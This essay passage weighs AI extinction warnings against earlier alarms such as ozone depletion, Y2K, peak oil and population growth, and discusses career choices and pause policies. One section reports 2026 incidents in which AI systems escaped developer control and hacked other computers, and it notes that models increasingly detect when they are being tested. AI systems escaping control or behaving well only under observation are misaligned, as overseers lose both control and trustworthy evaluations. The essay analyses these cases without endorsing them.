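Scientists' warning about the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, was correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 three researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had dropped by more than 30%, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted for Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and companies switched to substitutes. In a later simulation led by NASA scientists, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without those limits.

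This is a clear case of an averted disaster because there is evidence beyond the fact that the disaster didn't happen. Researchers measured the damage as it occurred, and the amount of chlorine in the air stopped rising and began to fall after production was cut.

People have also ignored correct warnings. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that it would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed the harm. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

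Before Covid, many experts had also warned that a new virus would cause a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so Covid is an odd example of a false alarm, although the headline of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, may suggest it was one. Lind's argument is mainly about hasty regulation, which can be a bad response even to a real danger.

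### Why the record contains no extinctions

Humanity's records can't include its own extinction. If ten past alarms had each carried a 20% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about an 11% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would have found no extinctions in their history, just like people in a perfectly safe world. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks.

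Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that only survivors can look back on past alarms. Teruji Thomas has argued that this creates no bias, and a comparison with Russian roulette supports him. Someone who survives ten rounds has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though nobody who died could draw any conclusion. Likewise, human survival is some evidence that past dangers were small, but it doesn't show whether the risks were small or zero. If each of ten alarms had carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all of them about 90% of the time.

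The blind spot applies to very few of the failures in this history. Famine in India, a computer breakdown or an oil shortage would have left billions of people to write about it, so their absence from the record is real evidence that those forecasts were wrong. But they provide little evidence about extinction, which most of those forecasters never predicted. Very few past forecasts claimed that a particular technology would soon kill everyone, and those include forecasts about nuclear weapons, which no nuclear war has yet tested.

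### What earlier forecasters left out

Forecasters of famine and of a collapse in oil supply were wrong mainly because they underestimated how people would respond to scarcity. High prices gave farmers and drillers a reason to produce more, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

People who fear AI expect a great deal from technology, whereas Ehrlich and the peak oil writers expected too little. Those failed predictions therefore give some support both to the claim that very capable AI is coming and to the hope that engineers will find ways to control it.

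That hope depends on people getting enough warning to fix things. Food prices rise in a shortage long before everyone starves. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, people think they have solved the problem of controlling AI, and then an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in disbelief. Nobody can adapt to a failure that gives no sign in advance. But a scenario with no visible signs is also almost impossible to check, so people who believe it need other evidence that AI could hide its aims so well.

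Incentives are different too. A farmer with better seeds sells more grain, and the public eats more. An AI company earns money from a more capable system immediately, while everyone would share the harm from losing control of it. Customers want AI that follows instructions, so companies profit from fixing faults that customers can see, but not from looking for a fault that would appear only in a much more powerful system. Protecting the ozone layer involved the same problem, and most companies changed only when a treaty made them. Mueller quotes a *New York Times* editorial with a hopeful lesson from such cases: society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

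The AI forecasters have at least considered human responses. According to Wennerberg, they have published several plans, including one in which the world slows down and waits until 2040 to build superintelligence and another in which it stops altogether. They call the second plan unrealistic, but they might be underestimating governments, much as Morgenthau did in 1979.

Forecasters could also be overlooking limits on intelligence itself. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. McKenzie notes that a computer can practise chess against itself millions of times, but nobody can practise that way with the real world. One of McKenzie's readers replied that returns to intelligence probably diminish at some point, but what matters is whether that happens before AI becomes dangerous.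 Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so there is no obvious reason for the limit to be at the human level.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) adds that Pinker has a poor record of predicting AI's limits. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would overcome failures at simple sums, but the next generation did. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, but the direction of the errors matters. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which was far too soon, but most recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. These errors don't establish how likely people are to lose control of AI. Pinker could still be right about limits on AI's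 power, because running a laboratory or winning a war takes more than reasoning.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Evidence about AI itself can change the estimate of risk much more than another past false alarm can. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) traces the public's fear to several episodes in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and hacked other computers. Hiltzik worries more about the people behind AI than about the systems themselves. None of the episodes led to a lasting loss of control, but they show that capable systems sometimes break limits their developers meant to enforce. When *Superintelligence* was published, this was still a theoretical concern.

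Test results are mixed. Some newer models break out of their test environments much less often than earlier ones, as one would expect if developers were learning to fix the problem. But models also suspect more often that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

How much a piece of evidence should change the estimated chance of a catastrophe depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A chance of 1 in 12 is the same as odds of 1 to 11. Evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real doubles those odds to 2 to 11, which is a chance of about 15%.

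| Starting estimate | Evidence half as likely if the danger is real | Twice as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 4% | 17% |

A factor of two seems more reasonable for the incidents of 2026 than a factor of ten. People who fear AI expected systems to slip out of control, but a sceptic who knows how often new software misbehaves would also have expected some trouble, especially when testers were looking for it. The factor would be larger if incidents became more serious despite repairs, and below one if they declined steadily in real use as well as in tests.

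Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. To reach that range from 1 in 12, Alexander would need evidence that, taken together, is roughly three to six times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. From 1 in 50, he would need evidence 12 to 25 times as likely, and the incidents alone are far weaker than that. The rest would have to come from the argument that more capable systems will be harder to control, which no earlier alarm can confirm or refute.

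## What the precedents suggest for careers and other causes if the AI forecast fails

Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years still thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't. People who choose careers in AI risk therefore have good reason to ask how a decade without a catastrophe would affect them, the credibility of later warnings and other causes. The earlier movements offer some guidance, although AI risk differs from each in at least one important way.

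| | Population | Y2K | Peak oil | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fixed was the deadline? | A named decade | Exact to the second | A range of years, often extended | Loose, from before 2029 to about 2040 or later |
| Was the work useful anyway? | Contraception yes, quotas no | Partly, because companies got newer systems | Energy analysis yes, stockpiles hardly | Testing and security yes, a pause mostly no |
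| Who paid the members? | Foundations and governments | Owners of the faulty computers | Mostly the members themselves | AI companies and a few large donors |
| How soon did errors show? | Within about ten years | Mostly in tests before the deadline | Within five to ten years | Within months for AI's abilities, with no clear test yet for loss of control |
| How coercive were the measures demanded? | Up to forced sterilisation | Mild | Mild | From disclosure laws to a worldwide halt backed by force |

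AI risk most resembles Y2K in who pays for the work. Its deadline is more like peak oil's, since forecasters disagree by a decade or more and can revise their dates without much embarrassment. The measures that some members demand are closest to those of the population movement, the only one of the three that asked governments to restrict people on a similar scale. Limits on AI would mainly burden companies and the people who might have used their products, a much less intimate harm than sterilisation.

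### If AI progress stalls

Peak oil is the closest precedent for a stall. Believers could compare their forecast with new production figures every month, but there was no single day when they had to admit that it had failed. People who expect AGI could likewise argue for years about whether progress had paused or ended. Few would announce a change of mind, and the first clear sign of one would probably be that newcomers no longer replaced the people who left, as happened at The Oil Drum.

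AI forecasts briefly faced doubt in late 2025, when many commentators thought the excitement about AI had gone too far. MIT Technology Review prepared a set of articles on correcting the hype, and *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces one of them, a collection of interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and others who were still worried. AI then improved faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected. So people who keep a belief through a disappointing year are not always being stubborn, and a real stall would be hard to recognise at first.

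People in AI safety would have more to lose than peak oil writers did. The Oil Drum's contributors were volunteers, but many people in AI safety live on salaries from AI companies or from donors whose wealth depends on those companies. If AI progress stalled, both sources of funding could shrink at once, just as the public was losing interest. Some campaigners see a stall as an opportunity, because companies with less money and public support would have less power to resist regulation. That is plausible for laws against fraud or unsafe products, but less so for laws against superintelligence, because legislators would have just seen that it didn't arrive as predicted.

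Of the adjacent causes, slower and more cautious work on AI safety would probably suffer most from a failed forecast. Gary Marcus complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomsday noise" has drowned out calmer predictions. He doubts that AGI is near, but he wants society to work much harder on safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long. Similarly, Campbell and Laherrère forecast conventional oil fairly accurately, but the public remembers the movement that predicted collapse. Greer, writing for Resilience in 2016, thought that any attempt to revive the cause would have to drop the phrase "peak oil" because its reputation was so bad.

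### If advanced AI proves safe without special effort

In this outcome the forecasters would be right about AI's abilities and wrong about the danger. Ehrlich was in that position when the world's population more than doubled without the famines he had predicted. AI companies might keep control of their systems because customers won't pay for software that disobeys them.

Ehrlich's career suggests that prominent members of the AI risk community would still do well. They could point to their record on AI's progress, as his admirers pointed to population growth, and many have done other work that people value. They would also have other problems to work on. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd already lists the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands as a top problem, alongside loss of control. But a new subject can divide a movement, as immigration divided John Tanton from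 Zero Population Growth. The AI risk community could also split if it turned from rogue AI to the power of AI companies, since many of its members work for those companies.

If the AI forecast fails, needless restrictions would do the most harm. A pause does little harm if AI has stalled, because there is little to hold back, but it delays real benefits if AI is powerful and safe. One commenter on Bouchard's post warned that even a democratic and carefully argued pause could be a serious mistake if it blocked AI that would have helped medical research and economic growth.

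Related causes could suffer as family planning did, by sharing laws and money with people who had a different aim. For example, a rule that makes companies report serious incidents is useful for ordinary accidents and crimes. But if its supporters had promoted it mainly as protection against extinction, opponents could later demand its repeal because the predicted extinction hadn't happened.

### If safety work succeeds and looks needless

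To outsiders, this outcome would look the same as the previous one. The precedent is Y2K, when programmers found and fixed real faults and many people concluded that there had never been a problem. Most of those heavily involved were dissatisfied with their rewards, and AI safety researchers can expect similarly little gratitude.

Sceptics would look for developers that had made little effort and come to no harm, as the Pollyannas did with countries that had barely prepared for Y2K. This comparison could easily mislead them into thinking that the effort had been unnecessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a strategy that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety techniques for others to adopt, and he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. If the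 strategy works, careless developers will be safer because of other people's efforts, much as schools that ignored Y2K were safer because software companies had sent out patches.

Developers could get better evidence from an experiment that hardly anyone did for Y2K. They could train two copies of a model, one with a given safety method and one without, then test both in isolation and publish the results. This is cheap for small models, but some of the behaviour people fear most may appear only in large ones. It would also help if outsiders recorded the faults that developers find and fix. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. Without such records, the public would depend on what companies chose to reveal. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there needed much less evidence for claims about how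 good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

The harm to related causes would come later and be harder to trace. People who oppose vaccines or deny climate change now cite Y2K as a reason to dismiss warnings, and people who want to ignore a warning about pandemics could cite a successful effort on AI in the same way.

### A researcher and a campaigner

Two hypothetical people are 28 in 2026. One is a machine learning researcher who joins a nonprofit to test whether AI models hide their aims. The other leaves a job at a charity to campaign full time for an international pause in AI development. By 2034, no AI catastrophe has happened.

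AI safety researchers are in much the same position as Y2K programmers were. Both jobs involve finding faults in complicated software, a skill other employers want. The researchers may even be better off, because Y2K programmers spent years on old code while their colleagues learned about the internet. But the programmers could test a repair by setting a clock forward, while the researchers may never know whether a fix removed a model's hidden goals, made them harder to detect, or was unnecessary because the model had none.

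If the AI forecast fails, an AI risk researcher could stay useful as family planning officials such as Sinding did. Millions of women wanted contraceptives whether or not famine was coming, and many businesses will likewise want to know whether they can trust an AI system with their accounts. The researcher might also leave the field, as the best peak oil analysts did when investors hired them for their knowledge of energy data.

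The researcher mainly risks scientific embarrassment. Transformer quotes a paper which warns that people studying scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of those who tried to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. Worried AI researchers could do the same with a model's odd behaviour. This would damage their reputation even among colleagues who had never believed in a catastrophe.

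The campaigner is closer to the peak oil writer, because both try to persuade the public that time is short. Organising, fundraising and drafting laws are general skills, but the campaigner's reputation depends on one demand. Todd describes the view that people who plan for very early AGI can find something else to do if it doesn't come, because they "probably haven't burned too many bridges". That applies more to the researcher than to the campaigner, who may have spent eight years attacking the companies and officials most likely to hire someone who knows AI policy.

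Unlike the Y2K programmer, the campaigner produces nothing that an ordinary business needs. Campaigners could follow the family planning official's example by also working for rules that would be worth having without a catastrophe, such as whistleblower protection. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who moved from philosophy through general policy work to lead a think tank's AI policy team, which suggests that policy skills carry over between subjects. But she was moving into a growing field, and leaving a discredited one might be harder.

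This should affect the choice more when the danger is less likely. Suppose a year of the researcher's work is worth 1 unit of good if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't, because more reliable AI is useful anyway. A year of campaigning is worth k units if the danger is real and nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance of danger, the researcher's year is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37 units on average, so k must be 3.7 for campaigning to do as much good. At a 50% chance, the researcher's year is worth 0.65 units, and k must be only 1.3. A campaigner can reasonably hope for more than 3.7, since one law can bind every company, but most campaigns don't win the law they want. If a needless pause did harm, k would have to be higher.

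These two people also lead their community in different directions. richard_ngo, a forum user who worked at OpenAI at the time, hoped that the AI safety community would know more about advanced AI than any other and have competent people ready when the public demanded regulation. He feared that activism would lead people to oppose useful research. He compared this to some environmentalists, who oppose nuclear power because it might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". Another user answered that researchers might achieve too little too slowly, while campaigners could build broad coalitions and win national laws.

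The precedents give some support to both views. The Oil Drum was a community of experts, but its writers still shared a mistaken view of how much oil companies could recover, so technical knowledge alone is weak protection against shared mistakes. But Zero Population Growth's members, who mostly campaigned, had even less chance of noticing that Ehrlich was wrong about food.

### Where the comparison breaks down

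Many people who work on AI safety work for the companies that build AI. Y2K programmers also worked for the owners of the faulty systems, but a bank had good reason to find out whether its accounts program would fail. An AI company may prefer not to hear that its next product should wait. Nonprofit staff have the opposite incentive, because donors fund them on the chance that the danger is real. These opposing incentives may help to correct errors about the danger. But both kinds of employer matter more if AI is important, so both have an incentive to give high estimates of how powerful it will become.

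AI will matter even if there is no catastrophe. Peak oil writers lost most of their subject when production kept rising, but a safety researcher could go on studying AI for decades. This makes it less risky to stake a career on the forecast. It also makes it easier to avoid ever admitting a mistake, because researchers can keep the same job and gradually stop mentioning extinction. Jensen's followers in Montana did much the same when they turned to choir practice and committee meetings.

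Finally, AI developers are acting on the fear of an AI catastrophe. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment (making AI act as people intend) and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Companies spent far more on Y2K, but they were protecting their own businesses, whereas Anthropic gave up time in a race against rivals.

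People disagree about how much difference the six-week delay makes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international coordination as well.

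Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news. The mathematician Olle Häggström supports a complete stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

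Critics also doubt Anthropic's motives. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A rule that slows everyone would tend to keep the leader in front. Karpf's main objection, that companies should not regulate themselves, applies even if Amodei is sincere. The delay, unlike that call, slowed only Anthropic, so it is some evidence that the company's leaders believe what they say. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because the officials who ordered the swine flu vaccinations were also sincere and were wrong about the epidemic.

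If the forecast fails, this involvement could make the loss of credibility worse. Critics could hardly accuse Ehrlich of having a commercial interest in famine, but they did accuse Y2K consultants of inventing a danger to sell the cure. That accusation would be even easier to make against AI companies, because they sell the technology they warn about.

### Dated predictions and conditions for changing course

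One safeguard is to make predictions that can be checked well before the expected catastrophe. Todd told 80,000 Hours that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Imagine that a sceptic puts the chance at 15%, and that an outsider initially finds the two views equally believable. If the automation happens by then, the outsider should consider Clark's view four times as likely as the sceptic's (0.60 / 0.15). If it doesn't, the outsider should consider Clark's view a little under half as likely as the sceptic's (0.40 / 0.85). A few independent predictions like this could settle the argument, though a single one can't.

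Such predictions need exact terms. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. Fortune (2026) judges that this proved largely true at Anthropic. Bouchard calls that defence an evasion, because Amodei narrowed the claim only after the date had passed. Bouchard's argument is stronger, since few people who heard the prediction would have thought it applied only to one company and some of its partners.

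Many people in the AI risk community have adopted this safeguard. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and Todd published his errors. Their dates have also moved in both directions. Bouchard complained that Metaculus's AGI forecast slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, but Wiblin brought his own estimate forward by about a year in 2026. This is a good sign, because people who are only protecting a belief tend to move the date later each time, as Jensen did. But nearly all these predictions are about what AI can do. Hardly anyone has published a dated prediction about loss of control that could be proved wrong, such as AI systems in ordinary use causing more serious escapes in 2028 than in 2026.

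Members have been more reluctant to say in advance what would make them change course. 80,000 Hours promised to work out the signs of failure but set no test. Valentine proposed reconsidering in 2028, and MacAskill plans to review his own focus after five years. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what would persuade it. In 2023 the company published a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it later loosened that commitment. Such conditions give outsiders little assurance, because a company can rewrite them under pressure from competitors.

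Most of the published conditions also don't cover the possibility that AI turns out to be less dangerous than expected. Lifland, for example, wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and would resume it slowly if China seemed determined to race ahead. This is a proper conditional plan, but the condition is China's behaviour rather than how dangerous AI proves to be.

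### Separate causes and measures that can be undone

Family planning eventually recovered some of its standing. Sinding credits British and American aid agencies and the Gates Foundation with making it a priority for donors again from about 2008, as part of women's health. That was possible because the case for contraception had never depended on famine. The lesson for causes close to AI risk is to keep an argument that would still hold if the AI forecast failed.

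Todd partly follows this advice. He says that much of the work against pandemics "would just be good in general", whether or not AI makes them more dangerous. But he also tells people in global health to think hard about how AI might affect their work. This is sensible as long as AI remains one consideration among several, but it would become risky if a malaria charity began to raise money mainly by mentioning AGI. 80,000 Hours has departed from this advice since 2025 by favouring work on pandemics where AI increases the danger.

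The last safeguard is to avoid irreversible measures that rest on a forecast alone. India's sterilisations and the Paddocks' plan to let some countries starve are the clearest warnings. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts something like this rule. He criticises people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them, and says a backlash was bound to follow. *Pacing the Frontier* is also consistent with the rule, because its signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt. Their request resembles that of the adviser who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine until the danger was clearer.

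People who expect a catastrophe can use the same rule to argue for a pause. Extinction is the most irreversible outcome, so they see building superintelligence as the reckless step and a pause as a way to keep options open. This is a serious argument, but a pause also does permanent harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die because of a year's delay. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 13,000. Many people in AI safety think a pause would lower it by far more. But someone who was certain of famine could have used a similar calculation to justify forced sterilisation, so a movement also needs limits on its methods that don't depend on how large the disaster is.

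Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks. People could still use current, safe AI. This is far less drastic than sterilisation, and governments could lift it. In 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists similarly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. A conference replaced the moratorium with safety rules the following February, and American officials relaxed those rules over the next several years as the feared outbreaks did not occur.

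Governments don't always relax their rules so readily. China kept its one-child limit for more than twenty years after fertility had fallen below the replacement level, partly because a large bureaucracy existed to enforce it. An agreement on AI would need inspectors and officials too, so it would be safer if it expired on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. Supporters of a pause could object that the agreement might then lapse just when the danger was greatest, but they would have to show at each renewal that the danger was still there.
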